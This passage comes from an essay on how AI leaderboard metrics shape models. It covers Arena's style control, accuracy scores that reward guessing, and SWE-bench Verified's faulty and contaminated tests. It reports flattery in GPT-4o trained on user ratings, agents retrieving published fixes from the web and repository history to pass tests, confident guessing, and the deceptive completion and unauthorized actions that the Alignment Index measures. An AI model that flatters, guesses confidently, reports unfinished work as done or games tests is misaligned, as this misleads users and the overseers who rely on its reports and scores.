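In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to emojis and tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggested this may be because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

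Those win rates do not account for differences between the models, but the regression does. In the regression, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, about an eighth of the weight for length. The weight for emojis was −0.004, or practically zero. When LMArena applied the extended correction, Grok 3 and Meta's emoji-filled experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. Emojis probably did little to raise Maverick's uncorrected score. Its long responses and cheerful tone are more likely to have raised it.

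### Whether style is a bias

Voters may be right to prefer a longer answer. LMSYS gave the example of explaining the reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. If the regression attributes some of that improvement to length, style control removes credit for real quality from the model's score.

Arena has also used the method to correct for biases that have nothing to do with quality. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles, and found that these votes favored the model on the left. It added a term to the regression to remove the advantage. That correction is hard to object to, but style control is more debatable because length can be part of what makes an answer good.

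The problem is even clearer with loading time, which the data company Scale AI also corrects for on its own arena, SEAL Showdown. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggested that they associated the wait with deeper thought. Correcting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. This may not have made the ranking fairer, because models that spend longer reasoning may also give better answers.

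Scale AI's data also confirm that voters outside Arena favor longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to write long answers, fell from first place to fourth after the full correction.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether style control improves a ranking. It uses data from Compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government. Its main formatting analysis covers 137,113 battles between 116 models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, after accounting for the models and other formatting.

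Correcting for formatting changed the ratings little overall, and the corrected ratings had a correlation of 0.985 with the originals. The change was statistically significant for 75% of the models, but with this many votes even a small change can be significant, and most models kept roughly the same position. Some models that use heavy formatting moved much further, such as the December 2025 version of Mistral Large, which fell from third place to 24th. When the team also corrected for length and language, the correlation fell to 0.931 and 36 models moved by at least ten places.

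Length was less dominant in the French data. In the full regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11% for bold text and 17% for a more varied vocabulary. The team measured length as a raw difference and LMSYS as a relative one, so the two sets of weights are not directly comparable. The estimates also depend on which features the regression includes, since the effect of bold text in the French data fell by almost half when the team added length and language.

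Zilinskas and colleagues compared Arena's rankings with and without style control against seven benchmarks that do not use votes. Style control slightly lowered the agreement with all seven, whereas one might expect it to raise agreement if it mainly removed a bias. For example, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures results across many tests, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of the differences was statistically significant, and each comparison covered between 10 and 38 models.

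This is weak evidence against the idea that style control reveals a model's true ability. The samples are small, and several of the benchmarks test mathematics or programming, while people also vote on explanations and advice. A clearer test would show users the same content with different formatting. LMSYS planned randomized trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending them two years later.

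### When the corrected score became the default

The date of the switch is hard to establish. In April 2025, LMArena's sentiment analysis still called the uncorrected ranking the "overall" one. When LMArena announced its relaunch as a company with a new website in May, it described style control as a feature but did not say whether it was on by default.

The search leaderboard, which ranks models that can search the web, provides the best clue to when Arena made the corrected score the default on the text leaderboard. Arena launched the search leaderboard on August 6, 2025, and announced on August 26 that it would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry score. That announcement makes sense only if the corrected score was already the default there, and probably on the text leaderboard too. Arena's changelog begins on July 14, 2025, and doesn't record the text leaderboard's switch, so the switch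 most likely happened between April and mid-July.

Arena explained the exception by saying that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and that it wanted to study those effects. It did not describe the differences. Perhaps a longer search answer more often contains extra information the user wanted.

Style control was still the default for text in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *chatbot arena*, a page that tracks model scores. Arena also publishes the uncorrected ranking, and its public dataset of the full leaderboard history contains both versions for text, vision, search and documents. The uncorrected score therefore became a secondary metric, which developers can still quote if their models do better on it.

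### Whether developers changed their models

If developers follow the headline metric, they had less reason to train models to give longer answers with more formatting after the corrected ranking became the default. Any change in their models should also be larger than the one after August 2024, when the corrected ranking was only an option. No published study isolates this effect.

The best available data on answer length come from YapBench, a benchmark that Borisov and colleagues built to measure unnecessary text. Its 304 prompts need only a short answer, such as a fact, a line of code or a request for clarification. For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest sufficient answer and counted how many extra characters each model used. They took each model's median excess in each of three groups of prompts, then averaged the three medians.

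GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the most concise of 76 models, averaging 23 unnecessary characters. Newer models tended to be slightly more verbose, but among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and verbosity was only 0.21, which would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The team fitted a single straight line through all the dates, which cannot show whether the trend changed in mid-2025. Answers to very simple questions may also differ from the ones that win votes on Arena.

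The French data include a few examples from after the switch. Judging by their version numbers, Mistral released its heavily formatted Large model in December 2025 and a similar Small model in March 2026. The Small model fell from ninth place to 33rd when Zilinskas and colleagues corrected for formatting. GPT-5.3, which was more concise, rose from 45th to 27th with the same correction. In July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked first on Compar:IA's live leaderboard, which corrects for style by default, and 47th without the correction.

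Arena's change of default evidently did not lead Mistral to give up heavy formatting. A company responding to the corrected score would be expected to release a more concise model, as OpenAI did, but OpenAI could have had many other reasons. In March 2025, before the switch, it had already released an update to GPT-4o that it said would use fewer emojis. Willison noted at the time that the updated model had reached second place on Arena.

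Arena's website also changed at about the same time as the formula. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the new version, which launched on May 27, 2025, and let users continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of models building on the winning answer. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered every Gemini model's score and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Prompts about coding and other hard problems had also become more common.

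The new votes do not affect the August 2024 comparison, which used one fixed set of votes. But they complicate any comparison of models from before and after the default changed, because developers faced a new formula and a different mix of votes at once. Voters' tastes seem to have changed little, since LMArena found that the style weights were fairly stable between April and July 2025.

### Feedback from a company's own users

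Developers would have reasons to train models to write long, friendly answers even if Arena did not exist. Customers may want such answers, and companies that run their own chatbots can collect ratings directly from users.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 illustrates the second possibility. The company updated the model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Early tests with a small number of users had looked good.

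In this case, a company produced an excessively pleasing model from its own product feedback, without a leaderboard. Arena could change its default formula without affecting that feedback. If developers did not visibly respond to style control, that would therefore not prove that they ignore Arena, because the pressure from Arena may have weakened while the pressure from their own users continued.

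The comparison has limits, because a model can flatter someone in a single plain sentence. The style control that LMSYS introduced in 2024 adjusts for length and formatting, so it would not detect this. LMArena's work on sentiment comes closer, but a positive tone is not the same as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

### The Alignment Index

Arena has since begun publishing measures that do not depend on which answer users prefer. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that also accounts for factual accuracy. On October 8 it added the Alignment Index, which Arena's *Product Changelog* describes as a benchmark of the safety and alignment of AI agents in real use.

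The index uses sessions in which Arena's users give tasks to agents, models that can take actions such as running code. It measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Deceptive completion presumably includes reporting a task as finished when it is not. A voter who sees only a confident final message could easily miss this, and correcting for the message's length would not reveal it.

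The Alignment Index has its own leaderboard, and Arena reports no effect on the main text ranking in either of its changelogs. A developer could lead the text leaderboard despite a poor index score, and gain nothing there by improving it. For readers of the text ranking, the index is a secondary metric, as style control was in 2024.

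## Accuracy scores that reward guessing

A test of factual knowledge has an answer key, so long answers and a cheerful tone should not raise a model's score. The usual headline metric is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy has a different weakness from the Arena score. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both count as zero, so guessing when unsure can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

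*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) argues that rewarding guessing with higher accuracy scores is one reason language models still hallucinate, meaning they confidently state plausible falsehoods. The paper, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the most explicit published case for changing headline metrics instead of adding secondary ones. Nature published a revised version under a different title in April 2026.

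### The case against adding another test

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't work it out from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a freshly pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

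Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. The explanation for why it still often guesses is the part that concerns leaderboards:

1. Most prominent tests give abstention zero, the same as a wrong answer.
2. Guessing therefore never lowers a model's expected score.
3. Developers choose models and training methods by their scores on these tests.
4. A separate hallucination test adds one score that favors caution, while all the others still favor guessing.
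5. So developers will keep building models that guess until the main tests change their scoring.

Guessing raises a model's expected score under these rules. A model that picks a random date when asked for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of getting a point, while abstaining guarantees zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

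The claim about developers has much less support. Kalai and colleagues assert that scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms, but they don't document a lab rejecting a more cautious model because its accuracy was lower. Sutskever's and Karpathy's remarks about training toward benchmarks support the claim in general terms, though neither was discussing abstention.

The 2025 paper quotes Stanford's annual AI Index report as evidence that extra tests have little influence. The report found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community." That is consistent with the paper's argument, but developers may also have ignored those benchmarks because they were poor tests or because customers never asked about them.

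### Ten popular tests

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examines ten tests from four leaderboards and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. The nine include multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software. A model that submits a wrong repair gets the same score as one that reports that it couldn't find one.

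The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4 under the grading instructions, while a fair reply with factual errors gets a 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly false answer.

Ten tests are a small sample, and the researchers chose which leaderboards to include. They left out Arena, where voters can prefer a response of "I don't know." But their choices were reasonable, and nine out of ten is a lopsided result. One of the four leaderboards, HELM Capabilities, belongs to a larger project that also has tests where "I don't know" is sometimes the correct answer. Those tests are on a separate safety leaderboard, and the project's website puts the capabilities leaderboard first.

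### How large a penalty stops a guess

The traditional remedy, familiar from some school exams, is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

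p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty L | Answer only if confidence is above | Equivalent credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.90 |

The last column shows another way to create the same incentive, which is to give partial credit for abstaining instead of subtracting points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0.75, and an error earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right.

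For example, if a model is 60% confident in an answer, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points when the penalty L is 1, so it should answer. When L is 3, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident but right half the time will answer too often and lose points, so a penalized score also measures calibration.

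### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it to compare two of the company's small models, the older o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The last two columns below apply the penalty formula to OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score with L = 1 | Score with L = 3 |
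|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, but 47 points lower when each error carries a one-point penalty. Almost any penalty reverses the order. If L is the penalty per error, the two scores are equal when 22 − 26L = 24 − 75L, so gpt-5-thinking-mini comes first whenever L is above about 0.04.

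The newer model probably also knows more. It declined to answer 52 of every 100 questions, and guessing just two of those correctly would have matched o4-mini's accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report in the Nature version that it overtook o4-mini on accuracy once the questions came with an explanation of how errors would be scored. The ordinary accuracy figures had mostly measured how willing the two models were to guess.

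SimpleQA's creators suggested a score that subtracts points for errors, according to a later paper that builds on their idea. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy has often been the headline metric for SimpleQA, despite its creators' intentions. So publishing a better metric alongside accuracy was not enough to make it the headline metric.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to include the penalty for errors in the question itself, an approach they call an open rubric. The instructions might state that a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If errors had no penalty, the instructions would be to make a best guess. The researchers propose adding such instructions to popular existing tests, including SWE-bench, instead of building new ones.

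If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model has to use the same level of caution on every question, and which model scores best may depend on the penalty. If each question states its penalty, a model can guess when the penalty is low and decline to answer when it is high.

The Nature version tests how the scoring would affect a lab's decision to adopt a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, independently, and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. Each cell gives the average SimpleQA score before and after adding this step.

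| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

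In this experiment, a lab that judged the step by ordinary accuracy would reject it for all four models. If the lab instead subtracted a point for each error, it would adopt the step for all four, even if the questions never mentioned the penalty.

Stating the rule also meant that the lab no longer had to sacrifice accuracy. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the slight gain in accuracy came from a different method than the earlier loss. When errors carried no penalty, the instructions forbade abstaining, so the researchers replaced the abstention step with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

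The experiment also shows that accuracy can understate a cautious model's knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 just because the question included an instruction to guess. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the extra step, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by never answering, so stating the penalty is not enough to make models well calibrated.

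Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A developer could therefore train a model to be cautious only when a prompt mentions such a penalty. The model would do very well on open-rubric tests but guess as readily as before in ordinary conversation, so its users would notice no difference.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

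Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, requires models to give a confidence level with each answer. The leaderboard's primary metric is accuracy, but it has long also listed calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, which can reveal overconfidence. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

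In June 2025, all reported accuracy scores on the exam were below 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. The models rated their answers as nearly certain, but most of the answers were wrong. These figures come from a single date, so they don't show whether accuracy and calibration both improved as developers worked on the exam.

Even a later fall in calibration error would be hard to interpret, because the error can fall without any work on calibration. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer but has 10% accuracy has a calibration error of 85 points. If its successor states the same confidence and reaches 40% accuracy, the error falls to 55 points. Evidence that developers had worked on calibration would have to come from models stating lower confidence on the questions they get wrong.

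A low calibration error does not mean that a model rarely hallucinates. A model that gave a false answer to every question, each with 0% confidence, would have a calibration error of zero. Kalai and colleagues use this example to explain why they don't regard calibration error as a measure of hallucination.

The metric has also become less visible. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, now uses HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from the exam. The official prompt still asks for a confidence score, but the company reports only accuracy, both overall and for the reasoning and knowledge halves. More honest confidence scores therefore don't improve a developer's position in its rankings.

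### A headline metric with an error penalty

Artificial Analysis has gone further than most test designers in penalizing errors. In November 2025 it launched AA-Omniscience, which puts a penalty in the headline metric. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without web search, and the instructions tell them that abstaining is better than getting an answer wrong. The score is

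100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

This is the earlier formula with a penalty of 1. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero.

The test has two secondary metrics, accuracy and the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. A rate of 86% means that the model gave wrong answers to 86% of those questions and abstained or was partly right on the rest. People can easily misread it as meaning that 86% of all the model's answers are wrong.

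At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8 and 36% accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions mainly to accuracy.

Jackson and colleagues admit that the headline metric has an obvious flaw. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. No developer had exploited this, as even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions.

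### From GPT-5.5 to Gemini 4

Developers have since taken very different approaches. The table gives published scores where they exist, and the rest are calculated from the metrics' definitions. For instance, GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86%, so it answered 37% of all questions wrongly (0.86 × 43%).

| Model and date of results | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Headline score | Hallucination rate |
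|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

The last row adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. The two November 2026 models were tested on a revised version of the test, so their results are not directly comparable with the others. The revised test has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

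OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 24, 2026, two days after the Nature paper and more than seven months after the first version. In Artificial Analysis' results that month, it ranked first on accuracy and third on the headline score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. It was more willing to guess than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers overall, because it knew many more of the correct ones. Whether hallucination got better or worse between the two models therefore depends on whether wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

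A high hallucination rate was avoidable, since other developers faced the same tests and built more cautious models than GPT-5.5. The website Live in the Future nonetheless called GPT-5.5's result "structurally inevitable" given how the industry measures accuracy. The arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists hallucination rates from June 2026 of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The post blames size and training on large volumes of factual text, but it compares too few models, with too many other differences between them, to establish that.

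xAI seems to have changed course most quickly. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% in November 2025, and by April 2026 a later model, Grok 4.20, had the lowest rate of any model on the test. By November 2026 Google held that position. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest headline score.

Gemini 4 Carbon left 37% of questions without a full answer, about as many as Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier (33%). But it gave far more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones, on harder questions. Its result therefore did not come just from refusing more questions. It is apparently much better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

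Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but comes third on the penalized headline score, behind another Claude model. The two measures also had different leaders in April. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is about 69%, up from 48% for Fable 5 in June, though the harder questions may explain part of the increase.

### A place in the Intelligence Index

AA-Omniscience also counts toward the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted composite score. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 8% in the index and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 4%. The weights are now 10% and 5%. The index doesn't encourage a strong model to guess, even though accuracy counts twice as much.

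Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 35. Attempting one more question would add about 0.08 index points if the answer is right and subtract about 0.13 if it is wrong, because the error rate is calculated over only the 40 questions the model didn't get right. The model should therefore answer only if it is at least 60% sure, as if a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 1.5. This gives models an incentive to abstain within a score that companies like to quote, though the incentive comes from a single test in the index.

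The best AA-Omniscience score rose from about 5 to 54 in the year after the launch, which is consistent with headline metrics steering developers. But accuracy rose too, and better models would have raised the score even if no developer had paid attention to the test. The fall in wrong answers at Google and xAI is more suggestive of the test's influence, because a developer that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to let its models abstain. GPT-5.5 is evidence against that influence. Google and xAI may also have been responding to customers or to their own hallucination tests.

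### Other reasons to guess or abstain

The SimpleQA comparison fits poorly with the argument that accuracy scores determine what developers build. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on that test. It made about a third as many errors. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Both happened while accuracy was the dominant headline metric. At most, accuracy scores have discouraged developers from reducing hallucinations, but have not stopped them.

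Customers may also like models that always answer. Compared with gpt-5-thinking-mini, o4-mini gave two more correct answers per 100 questions and 49 more wrong ones. Probably no one would want that trade if they could see which answers were wrong. But to users who can't check, o4-mini seems to help nearly every time, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gives no answer half the time. Training on users' ratings could then encourage guessing, much as it encouraged flattery in GPT-4o.

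Developers can also reduce errors by giving a model web search, which may be more useful to customers than teaching it to abstain. OpenAI notes that some models now get nearly 100% on SimpleQA, but argues that accuracy won't solve the problem because some questions have no available answer, however good the model or its tools. On those questions, an accuracy score still favors guessing over abstaining.

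There is no single correct penalty, either. As Kalai and colleagues note, making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit. The penalty also affects the rankings. On the November 2026 figures, Claude Fable 5.1 would rank above Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point, and below it at any higher penalty. Stating the penalty in the question makes the test fair to the model, but someone still has to choose the penalty used for the headline score.

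OpenAI employed three of the four researchers when they first published the argument, and a developer has an interest in blaming hallucinations partly on the tests. OpenAI was also free to lead its own announcements with a score that penalizes errors. But the proposed change would not obviously have helped the company. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but scored about −10 once errors counted against it.

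## The pass rate on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Its headline metric is the pass rate, the share of problems for which a model's fix passes a set of automatic tests. The benchmark runs the model's code rather than comparing it with an answer key because a bug can have many correct fixes. Developers can also train models on tests of this kind, which makes the pass rate an unusually direct target.

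Researchers released the original SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks, in 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of those tasks were hard or impossible to solve as written. OpenAI worked with the original researchers on a cleaner version. Software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and OpenAI removed the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw. The 500 tasks in the final set are mostly small. Reviewers estimated that 196 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

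### One task from issue to verdict

One of the tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that its kernS function crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The model receives this report, known as the issue, and a copy of SymPy from before the fix. It edits the code and submits its changes as a patch, without ever seeing the tests used to grade it.

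The grading software then runs two groups of tests. Those in the first group failed before the human fix and should now pass. For this task, they check that kernS returns the expression 2*x/(x-1). Those in the second group passed all along and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. The model resolves the task, and adds 0.2 percentage points to its pass rate, only if every test passes.

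### What the pass rate leaves out

A clear one-line fix to kernS earns the same credit as a fifty-line fix that is hard to read and maintain. Two models can also have the same pass rate when one costs ten times as much to run.

The pass rate also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, retries and instructions. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original tasks, GPT-4 resolved 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one, according to OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. Scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

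Extra attempts help too. If a model fixes a particular bug in 40% of its attempts, at least one of four independent attempts will succeed 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). The developer still needs a way to pick a working patch without seeing the hidden tests.

Anthropic published both kinds of score when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model resolved 72.5% of tasks in a single attempt, and 79.4% when Anthropic generated several patches for each task, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. Anthropic quoted the lower figure in the text of its announcement and listed both in the results table. Quoting the lower figure was more restrained than Meta's use of its Arena score, but Anthropic gave up little by doing so, since it already claimed the lead with 72.5%.

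### How the score rose

The pass rate more than doubled in 18 months.

| Date | System | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with the best open-source scaffold | 33.2% |
| December 2024 | Amazon Q Developer Agent | 55% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, single attempt | 72.5% |
| August 2025 | Best published score | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best published score | 80.9% |

The last two figures come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which says the score had by then become a standard metric in launches of leading models. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) calls the test the de facto standard for coding ability. OpenAI used the test not only in marketing but also to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous.

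Small differences between these scores mean little. With 500 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 points. Selecting among several attempts raised Claude Opus 4's score by 6.9 points, more than the best published score rose in the six months before February 2026.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and recommended that other developers do the same. It cited faulty tests and contamination.

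### Tests that are too strict or too lenient

OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that a model could not infer from the issue. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue. A model could solve the stated problem and still fail because it gave the function a different name.

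The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, so a model that solved everything except these would score about 84%. The best score was already close to that, which may explain why progress had slowed. Scores above that are suspicious, because a model can pass one of these tasks only by guessing the hidden requirement or already knowing it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

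Other tests are too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write plausible but wrong patches, then added tests that would catch them. They strengthened the tests for half the tasks and reran 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

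Some of those rejections are debatable. To resolve one issue, a patch had to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches handled passwords stored as text but not passwords stored as numbers, which the human fix converts to text. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numbers, and OpenAI's reviewers might have called the new test unfair.

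Even a few corrections can change which agent ranks first. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, found 169 wrongly accepted patches and changed 11 of 45 leaderboard positions. Amazon's agent had led by four tasks but was tied with its nearest rival after the corrections.

### Fixes that models remember

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. Each model could reproduce parts of the human-written fix or the issue text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected, so its audit shows that contamination exists but not how much it raised scores.

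Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect by disguising the projects. Their software renamed files and functions, reordered code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Three models' pass rates fell by between 6.0 and 11.2 points. A fourth model's fell by 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. Renaming accounted for most of the drop, while rewording the issue descriptions had almost no effect.

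The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks newer than the model, and it solved 17.27% of them (19 tasks) with or without the disguise. This supports their interpretation only weakly, because a drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been just four or five tasks.

Familiarity with a project is also not obviously cheating. A programmer who has worked on Django for years finds the right file faster than a newcomer. On a disguised version of one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 but submitted the same patch.

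*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead removed the tasks whose fixes had probably been in a model's training data. Pass rates on medium-difficulty tasks then fell by more than 20% in relative terms for the top ten submissions. Verified has at most 45 of these tasks, which are rated at one to four hours, so a handful could change the result. Wu and colleagues also found that the effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, and concluded that newer models generalize better. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark.

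None of these studies shows that a developer trained on the test deliberately. The tasks come from popular public code, which developers collect anyway. Contamination made the metric less reliable, but that could have happened even if nobody had been optimizing for it.

### Fixes that agents look up

An agent with internet access can find a published fix even if it doesn't remember it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified. In 63% of its successes, the agent had retrieved the fix from the web or from the project's later history, which was still present in the test environment. When Cursor blocked both routes, Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The pass rate of Cursor's own Composer 2.5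 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, but blocking retrieval lowered its score by only 14, so it could evidently have solved most of those tasks by itself. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Newer models may just be better at searching, or training that rewards passing tests may have taught them to take the easiest route. Jain's results don't distinguish between these explanations. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their test environments.

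### What maintainers thought of passing patches

A patch is useful to a software project only if the project's maintainers, who approve changes, would accept it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

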